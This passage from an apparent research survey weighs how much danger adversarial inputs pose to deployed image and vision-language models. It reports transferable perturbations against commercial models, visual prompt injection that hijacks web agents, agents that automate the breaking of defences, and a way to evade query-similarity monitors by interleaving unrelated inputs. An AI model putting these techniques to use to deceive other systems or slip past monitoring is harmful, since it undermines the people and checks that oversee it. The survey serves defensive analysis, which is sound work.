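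Evtimov and colleagues support this view less fully than the others do, and only if it covers crafted inputs of every sort, including crude ones. They consider small pixel changes, the focus of most research, "not a significant concern" for real deployments, because few real attackers can make such changes and none has to use only those. They therefore conclude that even defences that work against these changes give no guarantee against the attacks a deployed system is most likely to meet.

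### More targets and larger payoffs

Figures from late 2026 show the scale of deployment. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts on Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, October 2026). A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026).

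These numbers measure use, which is only a rough guide to exposure. Many businesses use AI for text their own staff type in, which gives a stranger little chance to interfere. A count of rides doesn't show that anyone can fool the cars, and attacks on commercial cars have often failed.

Scale matters most when an attacker can develop an attack once and reuse it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack costs $50,000 to develop, works on 1% of the systems it reaches, and earns $10 each time it works. The attacker brings in $10,000 from 100,000 systems, which is a loss, but $100,000 from a million systems running the same models, which is a profit. Papernot made a similar point in *Learning Securely*: "for an adversary, sometimes just a small success rate is enough."

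The calculation assumes that reaching one more system takes almost no extra effort. That is roughly true of a picture on a popular website, but not of a sticker that someone has to put on each road sign. Evtimov and colleagues apply the same reasoning to defence. They advise designers to raise the work factor, a computer-security term for the effort an attacker must spend, until the attack isn't worth the reward. For example, an object shaped to fool a car's depth sensors is conspicuous and hard to manufacture.

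### Inputs from strangers

A factory camera pointed at one conveyor belt gives outsiders few chances to supply an input, while an agent that shops on the web processes pictures that any seller can upload. Each new source of input that the agent's owner doesn't control adds to the attack surface.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested this case with perturbed pictures on the pages of a web shop. The agent could defend itself with little computation by compressing the pictures or adding random noise to them before viewing them. Against an attacker who did not know about the defence, robust accuracy was 40.0% with compression and 39.6% with noise. When the attacker knew which defence the agent used and could optimise through it, robust accuracy fell to 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise. The test used 60 pages and perturbations large enough to notice, so the exact percentages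 are uncertain, but the drop is far larger than the margin of error.

Software usually deals with this problem by checking inputs and rejecting invalid ones. A web form, for example, strips out characters that could carry commands to a database. Evtimov and colleagues wanted machine-learning systems to have similar checks, so that a car would ignore a projected image of a road sign and a voice assistant would reject a recording of its owner. They found that the methods for doing this were less robust than the models they were supposed to protect, partly because of the available data. The large image collections did not distinguish printed objects from real ones, and the standard dataset for detecting fake recordings had 18,000 utterances, compared with more than 65,000 in a dataset for transcription. A filter that is itself a trained model may also be vulnerable to the attacks it is meant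 to block.

Some input channels are harder to exploit than others. Evtimov and colleagues contrast a cloud service, where the attacker supplies every pixel, with a camera, where the attacker has to build or project something. In their tests on video, physical adversarial objects worked in some frames and failed in others. They suggest treating this inconsistency as a sign of attack.

### Interfaces that let attackers rehearse

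Many companies offer their models over the internet to anyone with an account, so an attacker can test an input before using it. Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel showed in 2016 that an attack might need little testing. They sent 800 queries to each of two image classifiers, one hosted by Amazon and one by Google, and trained substitute models on the answers. *Learning Securely* reports that adversarial inputs built on the substitutes fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89%.

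Rehearsal mattered even for well-informed attackers. Evtimov and colleagues knew every software component of the systems they attacked and the models' architecture and parameters, but they seldom succeeded on the first attempt. They recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs, much as a website locks an account after too many wrong passwords. They also cite work by Chen, Carlini and Wagner on detecting series of queries that look like attempts to estimate a gradient.

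A public interface also gives the defender a record of who asked what, but an attacker who can rehearse on a private copy of a similar model leaves no such record.

### Shared encoders and open weights

Such copies are easy to get. Developers of vision-language models often start from a ready-made vision encoder, and many have used one from the CLIP family. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. OpenAI published the first CLIP encoders, and other groups have published many variants. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists the encoders that several models use. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP ViT-L/14, and BLIP-2 uses a closely related one, while Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 have their own encoders.

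Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, tested how far one perturbation could travel across this family. They looked for a single δ, to be added to every picture, that solves

min over δ of the average, over pictures x and encoders fᵢ, of sim( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x) )

where sim measures how similar two embeddings are, and no pixel value may change by more than ε = 12/255. Minimising it pushes each altered picture's embedding away from that of the original. Using all the encoders at every step would be slow. The method instead picks a few each time, favouring those that the current perturbation fools least, and takes one step of projected gradient descent.

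Huang and colleagues then tried the perturbation on nine CLIP encoders that they had not used in the search. It cut classification accuracy by an average of 48% of its original value when built with a single encoder, and by 76% when built by drawing on 64. The perturbation also affected vision-language models, though less evenly. Scores for captions on a standard set of photographs fell by 64% for BLIP-2 and 30% for LLaVA, while MiniGPT-4's score on one set of questions fell by only 4%. They have published a collection of these perturbations, so an attacker doesn't have to compute one.

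The encoders in commercial models may differ from any public encoder. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models may still inherit the weaknesses of their visual front ends. Its attack matches a target picture as a whole and region by region, and varies brightness and colour balance during the search so that the perturbation depends less on the quirks of any one encoder.

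Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, report some of the highest success rates on commercial models. They built the attack using three public CLIP encoders, without querying the commercial models. Like Zini and colleagues, they moved each picture's embedding towards that of a target picture, but they also used captions of the target. Earlier attacks compared only the encoder's final output, while theirs compares several of its late layers, because they had found that encoders in different models resemble one another there too. With ε = 16/255, the attack succeeded on average 77.1% of the time on ten commercial models, ranging from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3.

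Two choices in the experiment affect that figure a lot. One is the budget. At the more common 8/255, the average over six of the models was 47.7%, against 81.4% at 16/255. The other is what counts as success. Nie and colleagues had a language model compare the target model's description of the altered picture with its description of the target picture, and counted any similarity score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) gives results for a threshold of 0.8. Both papers include an earlier attack called M-Attack, which allows a rough comparison:

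| Target model | M-Attack success, similarity above 0.5 | M-Attack success, similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 2.1% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 5.7% |

The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the threshold probably explains most of the gap. An attacker who wants a model to give a particular description needs a closer match than one who only wants it to overlook something.

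Variety among encoders also gives some protection. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that must respect price limits, tested its perturbations on four encoders. They succeeded 82% of the time on a standard CLIP encoder and 52% on a CLIP variant, but 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, both classed as outside the CLIP family in the paper. These figures are rounded and come from a preliminary test. An attacker can respond by building perturbations on more models. Against GPT-4o, perturbations built on one open model worked 13% or 16% of the time, and those built on two worked 41% of the time. Adding two more models raised the rate by only four more percentage points.

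Many security specialists favour openness because it lets more people find flaws. Evtimov and colleagues point out that publishing a machine-learning model's parameters also enables strictly stronger attacks, because it gives outsiders white-box access. The designers they observed preferred secrecy, but secrecy protects less when anyone can download a component closely related to the secret one.

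### Outputs that trigger actions

A wrong caption may only annoy the person who reads it, but it does more damage when software acts on it before anyone reads it, as when a shopping agent places an order or a moderation system approves a picture.

Nie and colleagues tested moderation by asking commercial models whether pictures contained violent, sexual, shocking or illegal content. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it, while Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Having GPT-5.5 reason at length before describing a picture raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%, which fits the earlier evidence that the damage happens in the encoder.

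Attackers can also hijack web-browsing agents through what a page displays. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers built such pages against one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, kept those that worked in at least two of three runs, and showed them unchanged to agents running on two other models. The pages compromised the new agents more than 80% of the time in all 42 combinations of model, agent and defence. Because the researchers kept only pages that had already worked, this figure measures how well a successful attack can be reused, not how likely an attacker starting from scratch is to succeed.

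Larger systems create another problem because one model often works on the output of another. Evtimov and colleagues found that many vulnerabilities came from the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs, and that making each model more accurate did not fix them. If the first model let an invalid input through, later models received data they were not built to handle, and an attacker could exploit their behavior or at least learn from it.

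### Slow repairs

Developers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines and sending out a patch. A trained model has no faulty line to change, so the developer retrains it on new data, which can alter its answers to any input, including those it used to get right.

Other parts of the system may also depend on the existing model's outputs. Evtimov and colleagues describe products in which other code relied on a model's outputs following a particular statistical pattern, and products that stored a model's outputs for later use. In the second case, engineers had to keep the old model running beside its replacement until the new one had processed enough data. Vulnerabilities therefore often persisted long after the team knew about them. The researchers advised leaving the model unchanged and putting separate defences in front of it, because engineers can replace those quickly.

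Hardware can make the delay longer. A car or security camera may stay in service for many years with a processor too small for a newer model, and some cheap devices never receive updates. An attacker can buy such a device and study it for as long as they like. Cloud services are easier to update because the provider can replace a model for every customer at once.

Newer models aren't always safer, however. At the 0.8 threshold, the strongest attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* succeeded 54.3% of the time on GPT-4o and 17.7% on GPT-5.4. Its success rate fell from 29.9% on Gemini 2.5 to 25.5% on Gemini 3.1, but rose from 25.0% on Claude 4.6 to 30.7% on Claude 4.7.

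### Attacks written by AI

Building a new attack used to require a specialist, which kept the number of capable attackers small. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured whether AI agents could do the work. They collected 51 implementations of published defences against adversarial images, and gave an agent the code and 1,000 pictures to attack. The agent worked in four stages:

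1. Get the defended model to run and return a probability for each label.
2. Rewrite it so that gradients can pass through. Many defences include a step that blocks them, so this was often the hardest part.
3. Try the fast gradient sign method, to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
4. Extend it to an attack with many steps.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half the original level. In March 2025 the best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 21% of the defences. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. Across the models tested, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. By July, in the conference version of the paper, an agent running on Claude Opus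 4 broke 30%, and several agents together broke 37%. Models have improved a lot since, so these figures are best read as a lower bound on what current agents can do.

Eniolade's experiment gives a more recent idea of the cost. Agents received a small clinical prediction model, patient data and a written specification, but no working code, and had to program four tests, including the fast gradient sign method and a search for the decision boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs, for totals of $12 and $8 respectively, or less than a dollar a run. Because the specification spelled out each algorithm, the results show that agents can carry out known attacks cheaply, but they are little evidence of whether agents can invent new ones.

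Two other studies do concern the invention of attacks, mainly on language models and agents. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents repeatedly proposed an attack algorithm, ran it, and built on the results without human help. Their algorithms beat more than 30 existing ones against models whose parameters they could access. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) used a similar loop against agents running in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. Its attacks worked 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best existing search method. Some of that lead came from using a stronger model to do the research. When every method used the same model, the new method tied for best on one of three test sets and led on the other two.

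Human researchers have also improved their attacks. Nie and colleagues compared their new method with M-Attack and a second method published in 2025, running all three with the same three public encoders. The older attacks averaged 36.2% and 44.0% on the ten commercial models, and the new one averaged 77.1%. Defenders can use the same tools. Eniolade designed the clinical task for hospitals that want to audit their own models, though someone must still repair any flaws an audit finds.

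### Putting numbers on the argument

A simple model shows what the growth argument needs in order to hold:

successes = systems × attempts per system × success rate

If a million systems face one attempted attack a year for every thousand systems, and 10% of attempts succeed, there are 100 successful attacks a year. The table shows what happens if the number of systems grows to 8 million while better defences halve the success rate, along with two other cases. All the figures are invented.

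| Case | Systems | Attempts per system | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 0.001 | 10% | 100 |
| More systems, better defences | 8 million | 0.001 | 5% | 400 |
| More systems, defences and attacks improve equally | 8 million | 0.001 | 10% | 800 |
| More systems, better defences, same total number of attempts | 8 million | 0.000125 | 5% | 50 |

In the second row, successful attacks quadruple although the defences are twice as good. To keep the total at 100, the success rate would have to fall to 1.25%. But the risk to any one system halves, from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 20,000. A regulator counting incidents could therefore conclude that things are getting worse, while a person deciding whether to use a personal agent could conclude from the same numbers that they are getting better.

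The model also gives every successful attack equal weight and produces only an average. If many products share an encoder, they will tend to fail at the same time. An average of 400 a year could then mean several years with few successes followed by one in which a single attack works on thousands of systems.

The last row best supports critics of the argument. It assumes a fixed number of attackers with a fixed amount of time, so attempts do not increase as systems multiply, and successes fall by half. People who hold the growth view expect larger payoffs and cheaper tools to draw in more attackers. Doug Tygar, a Berkeley computer scientist, said in *Learning Securely* that attacks would almost certainly increase as machine learning became prevalent. The two sides therefore disagree about the attempt rate, which laboratory experiments cannot measure because the experimenter decides how many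 attacks to make.

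## The view that attackers have easier routes and whole systems absorb errors

Many security specialists accept the laboratory results but doubt that crafted inputs will do much harm. They usually argue that attackers rarely need a change that nobody can see, that attackers take the easiest route, which seldom involves the mathematics of the model, and that a company that does face such attacks can often protect itself better by adding safeguards around the model than by making the model itself robust. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

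### What attackers are free to change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product that someone would want to attack and where the attack would fail if a person could see the change. They could not find one. They sorted attacks by what the attacker is free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
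|---|---|
| A given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks or sounds ordinary | A television advert that gives a voice assistant a hidden command |
| Anything that carries a required content | Spam, or a malicious program that must still run |
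| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People who stream pirated matches crop the picture or film a television screen. Their viewers notice but don't mind, because they want to see the match. A spammer has no original image to preserve and can design one from scratch.

The same reasoning applies to newer targets, such as shopping agents. A seller who wants to mislead one chooses the product photo, so the photo only has to look normal to human shoppers, who have no original to compare it with.

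Gilmer and colleagues also tested a network that Mądry's group had trained on handwritten digits, using attacks it was not built to resist. The network was then the best defence against small changes, defined as at most 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that altered only the background and left the digit readable reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also made the network misclassify the digit, typically within about six tries, and required no knowledge of the model.

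These results suggest that researchers have concentrated on the wrong attacks, but they give people who run classifiers no reason to feel safer, because an attacker who can make large changes is harder to stop than one who can make only small ones.

Every classifier makes some mistakes, so an attacker may not need to alter an input and can instead submit ordinary ones until one gets the wrong label. Adversarial training usually makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Gilmer and colleagues therefore argue that a defence that adds everyday errors should count as less secure unless its designers can show otherwise. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow disagreed, arguing that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method finds such errors very reliably in undefended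 models.

### The cheapest route

A common example in this research is a stop sign with small alterations that make a driverless car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is much easier. It takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. Wind sometimes blows signs down too, so the designers of driverless cars already have to handle missing signs. A subtle alteration, however, may go unnoticed for longer and be easier to deny.

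Similarly, a driver could print a number plate that a traffic camera misreads, but a person may review the photograph before anyone pays a fine. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would prevent both the reviewer and the software from reading it.

Some published attacks assume so much access that the attacker would have simpler options. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines an attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the detection model's parameters and much of the access log. A typical week's log had about 82,000 entries, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Getting the rest would probably take help from the hospital's IT staff, who could bypass the detector.

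In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) turn this reasoning into a general method. An attack is likely if it brings the attacker a large benefit at a low cost, where cost includes working time, expertise and the risk of getting caught. The defender combines that likelihood with the damage the attack would do, and pays for a countermeasure only if the risk justifies the price. The researchers reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 27% did not mention cost.

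They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part of attacking a malware detector is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious features in common, not computing the adversarial change. Berlin expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. This is a company's prediction about its own product, and it is weak evidence about an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Berlin's account of the costs does suggest that cheaper gradient calculations alone will not change much. Coding agents could matter more if they also reduce the cost of building the tool.

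The cryptographer Bruce Schneier reached a similar conclusion from the history of encryption in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, an essay first published in 2020 and posted on his blog, Schneier on Security. Machine-learning security reminded him of code-breaking research in the 1990s, when academics were publishing many mathematical attacks on ciphers. Intruders mostly ignored the mathematics and exploited flaws in the surrounding software, which was much less secure, so even ciphers that academics considered broken often remained usable. Similarly, someone who hacks into a vision system could swap the labels for "stop" and "45 mi/h". The system would then misread every such sign, however robust its classifier was.

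Schneier also explains where the comparison fails. Submitting a crafted input is normal use of the system and much safer for the attacker than breaking into a network. Crafted inputs may also scale better than hacking, which requires work on each target computer. A person with a printer and an account on a website may have no way into the company's servers, so a crafted input could be their easiest route.

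### Safeguards around the model

A wrong label does harm only if the rest of the system acts on it. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, describe how Facebook filters spam. The system looks first for signs of automation, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual patterns of activity, and last uses classifiers to examine the picture or text itself. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which of these checks was responsible, so it is hard to know what to change.

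A single spam post earns very little, so a spammer has to post a lot, which the earlier layers are designed to detect. Those layers offer less protection against someone who wants to get just one abusive picture of a particular person onto the site.

Eykholt and colleagues tested a safeguard that leaves the model unchanged. An attacker who builds an adversarial input by querying a model sends it a series of nearly identical pictures. Their monitor stored the last 50 queries and raised an alarm when a new one was too similar. Without the monitor, a black-box attack succeeded in all 100 trials against both an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one, after an average of 63 queries for the ordinary classifier and 72 for the trained one. With the monitor, the attack succeeded before detection in 24 trials against the ordinary classifier and 13 against the trained one. Monitoring helped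 more than adversarial training, but the two defences worked better together.

An attacker who sent enough unrelated pictures between the suspicious ones could push the earlier queries out of the monitor's memory, and then succeeded almost every time. The extra pictures make an attack slower and more expensive, and an attacker who underestimates the size of the memory is still detected. But a monitor can't detect preparation on public encoders, which is how Nie and colleagues built their attack on commercial models.

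### When robustness is worth its price

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the expected cost of errors with and without a robust model. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An everyday mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as it gets everyday ones wrong. The expected costs per input are then:

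ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The robust model is cheaper, before counting the cost of building it, if

cₐ · p · (A − z) > cₙ · (1 − p) · z

The left side is the loss that the robust model prevents under attack, and the right side is the loss from its extra everyday mistakes. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition reduces to z < A · p. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate to be the better choice. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of real models in which one defended model was preferable only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

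The table applies the formula to two cases, using invented figures. One is a model that sorts a company's own scanned documents by department. The other is a model that checks faces when people open accounts, with no staff monitoring the checks.

| | Document sorter | Unattended identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs a year | 1 million | 1 million |
| Accuracy of ordinary model | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy of robust model | 90% | 95% |
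| Share of inputs that are attacks | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of an everyday mistake | $1 | $2 |
| Cost of a successful attack | $10 | $5,000 |
| Attack losses that robustness prevents | $90 | $4.75 million |
| Cost of extra everyday mistakes | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Attack rate at which robustness breaks even | about 1 in 180 | about 1 in 79,000 |

The company would lose almost $50,000 a year by making the document sorter robust, even if the new model cost nothing to build. Attacks would have to be about 550 times as common for the company to break even. Few outsiders can reach the sorter, and they would gain little by sending a letter to the wrong department.

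For the identity check, robustness saves about $4.7 million a year, which could pay for a lot of development. That figure uses a generous assumption about how well robust models work, but even if half of the attacks still succeeded, the saving would be about $2.4 million. At that rate, a fraudster with five independent tries would get through 97% of the time, so the company would also need to limit the number of attempts.

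Raff and colleagues would look for safeguards outside the model first. They suggest requiring a credit card or a cryptographic key before anyone can use the model, adding rules written by people, retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working, and having staff check a random sample of decisions. If such measures stopped nine in ten attacks on the identity check before they reached the model, the robust model would save only about $415,000 a year and might no longer be worth building.

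In the 2023 version of the paper, Raff and colleagues describe criminals in China who obtained $77 million through a government invoice system that used face recognition. The criminals animated stolen photographs and, according to Eykholt and colleagues, used a modified phone that bypassed the camera and fed the images straight to the software. A classifier trained to resist small perturbations would probably not have helped, because the images were good likenesses of the people being impersonated. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key.

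The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of how often attacks happen and succeed. Raff and colleagues set the likelihoods in their general risk table by judgement. They also cite a 2021 study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, while those with full knowledge succeeded 100% of the time. Nie and colleagues' average success rate of 77% on commercial models suggests that this gap has narrowed, at least for some tasks and for fairly large perturbations.

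### Replies from the growth view

People who expect the danger to grow can accept much of this but argue that the easiest route today may not stay the easiest. As companies fix their software and improve their account checks, attacking the model becomes relatively more attractive. Raff and colleagues agree that if a company improves only its standard security and its models' accuracy, adversarial attacks will eventually take the least effort. They advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, and governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to assess their exposure now. A government's opponents may include other states, which have the resources to try several routes at once.

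Another reply is that many systems, such as shopping agents and automatic moderation, have little around the model to absorb its errors. Adding a second check helps only if the two checks fail on different inputs. If each check misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when the same attacks fool both. That could easily happen in products that use related encoders for both checks.

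The lack of reported attacks is also weak evidence that they don't happen. Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector and found mostly simple tricks, such as blurred logos. They add that it is extremely difficult to prove whether someone used gradients to make a given input. If investigators had a 1% chance of recognising each successful attack, there would still be a 37% chance of no reports after a hundred of them. Sceptics can answer that people notice the missing money after a large theft, even when nobody understands the method. That is a good answer for bank fraud, but a poor one for a moderation system that approves a banned picture, because no money goes missing.

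Random checks of a system's decisions can provide better evidence, but rare attacks take a great many checks to measure. To be 95% confident that attacks on the identity check are rarer than the break-even rate of 1 in 79,000, staff would have to examine about 237,000 randomly chosen inputs and find no attacks. They would also have to be able to recognise an attack.

### What would count against the sceptics

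Evidence that criminals were making or buying crafted inputs while easier routes were still open would be more telling than another successful attack on an isolated model, because sceptics already accept that such attacks work. For example, police might find substitute models and attack code on a fraud gang's computers, or criminals might sell ready-made perturbations for less than the price of a stolen account.

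The claim about visibility would be in doubt if someone found a profitable attack that worked only because nobody could tell the altered input from the original. Testing the claim about safeguards requires a complete product with its monitoring, account checks and human reviewers in place. If crafted inputs regularly got past all of them, and adding further safeguards cost more than making the model robust, the advice to protect the system first would be wrong for that product.

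## The view that robust classifiers can be built

Other researchers think the model itself can be repaired. Mądry and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "secure neural networks are within reach". They treated robustness as a precisely specified engineering goal, in which the designer chooses the set of changes an attacker may make and then builds a classifier whose answer stays correct under all of them. Such a classifier would lower attackers' success rate in the growth calculation above, and if it gave up little accuracy, it could be worth having even behind good safeguards.

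### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training is the most widely used method. It tackles the min-max problem from the first section, in which an inner attack finds the most harmful permitted perturbation and an outer step finds weights that keep the loss low under that attack. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues permitted every perturbation that changes no colour value by more than 8/255. Training repeats these steps many times:

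1. Take a small batch of training pictures and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each picture with seven steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, using their correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, then discard the attacked pictures.

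Adversarial training computes a new perturbation each time an image reappears, because the model's weights have changed and the old perturbation may no longer be the most harmful.

Step 4 lowers the loss on the current worst perturbation, but each update may change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that the update still helps if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true worst case. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily in their experiments.

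Using a weak attack in step 2 can leave the network vulnerable to stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the fast gradient sign method at large perturbation budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of perturbations that method produces but had no resistance to multi-step attacks.

The inner attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the computation in a common version with ten attack steps. They measured it in forward passes, each of which is one run of a picture through the network. Computing a gradient for the weights takes as much computation as about two more passes, and computing one for the picture alone takes as much as about one.

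| Part of one training step | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a gradient for the picture | – | 20 |
| Run on the unaltered picture, for use in the attack | – | 1 |
| Forward passes for the final loss | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient for the weights | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 27 |

Adversarial training therefore takes about nine times as much computation per step as ordinary training. The counts in the last two rows double because this version uses a loss called TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the unaltered and altered pictures. Developers can adjust the penalty's weight to trade accuracy on unaltered pictures against robustness. By the same count, the original seven-step method without TRADES takes 17 passes, nearly six times as many as ordinary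 training.

Adversarial training also needs more data than ordinary training, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, made more with a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. They generated five million pictures, specifying a class for each so that it came with a label, and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. Each round of training still used 50,000 pictures, 30% original and 70% generated, so it took no longer than before.

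The quality of the generated pictures strongly affected robust accuracy. One million pictures from a newer diffusion model worked about as well as 100 million from an older one, although people could not tell the two models' pictures apart. Bartoldson and colleagues later used 300 million generated pictures and reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46% for the 2017 network. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains from also training the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representation of each picture.

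The method assumes that the developer knows which changes an attacker will make. In the OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) regard this as a more basic drawback than the cost. People can usually judge whether a given change alters the correct answer, but nobody can list in advance all the changes that leave it the same. For example, the digit classifier that resisted small changes failed when Gilmer's group altered the background.

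Mądry and colleagues also limited their claim to attackers who rely on gradients. They compared this to cryptography, where designers assume that an attacker has limited computing power. The comparison is generous, because cryptographers have studied the difficulty of their problems for decades, whereas Mądry and colleagues' evidence is that many restarts of one attack ended at similar losses.

### How large a robust network may have to be

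Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could not learn from strong attacks. Some gave every picture the same label, although they learned to classify well with ordinary training. A robust classifier can need a much more complicated boundary than an ordinary one because it has to separate the boxes around the training pictures, each containing every permitted version of a picture, rather than only the pictures themselves.

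Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a theoretical reason to expect this. A model with about n parameters can usually fit n training examples, just as n unknowns are usually enough to solve n equations. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under certain conditions, fitting the examples *smoothly* takes about n × d parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input. For a model with p parameters that fits its training data closely, and ignoring constants and logarithms,

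Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n·d / p)

Suppose a model is fitted to a million examples with 100 values each. If the model has a million parameters, its Lipschitz constant (the most its output can change per unit of change in the input) is at least about 10, so a small perturbation can have a large effect on some inputs. With 100 million parameters, the lower bound falls to about 1.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost every point. A smooth function chosen in advance is therefore very unlikely to match random labels. If its Lipschitz constant is L, it matches all n labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For at least one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the data, p must be at least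 about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

Bubeck and Sellke then applied the result to real pictures, which they call highly speculative. Because neighbouring pixels are closely related, they replaced the number of values per picture with a smaller "effective dimension". They estimated that a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, the estimate was 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. On this account, robust ImageNet classifiers did not yet exist because nobody had trained a large enough network.

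The ImageNet figure depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke assumed it was roughly 2,000, about a hundredth of the number of values in a picture, but they also cite an estimate of about 40. With 14 million pictures, an effective dimension of 40 would require only about 560 million parameters, which some networks already had. The theorem also concerns ℓ2 distance and training data, while the experiments measured ℓ∞ robustness on new pictures. It gives only a minimum size, so a network that meets it may still not be robust.

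Later theory has both extended and weakened the result. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes work by Das and colleagues that extends it from squared error to the losses classifiers commonly use. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that about n parameters may be enough for data without isoperimetry. If so, lack of size is a less convincing explanation for the failures so far, but a robust network might also take much less computing power to build. Experiments have not settled the matter. Zaremba and colleagues describe an adversarially trained ImageNet network from 2024 with about a billion parameters, still only a tenth of the low end of Bubeck and Sellke's estimate.

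### Voting over noisy copies

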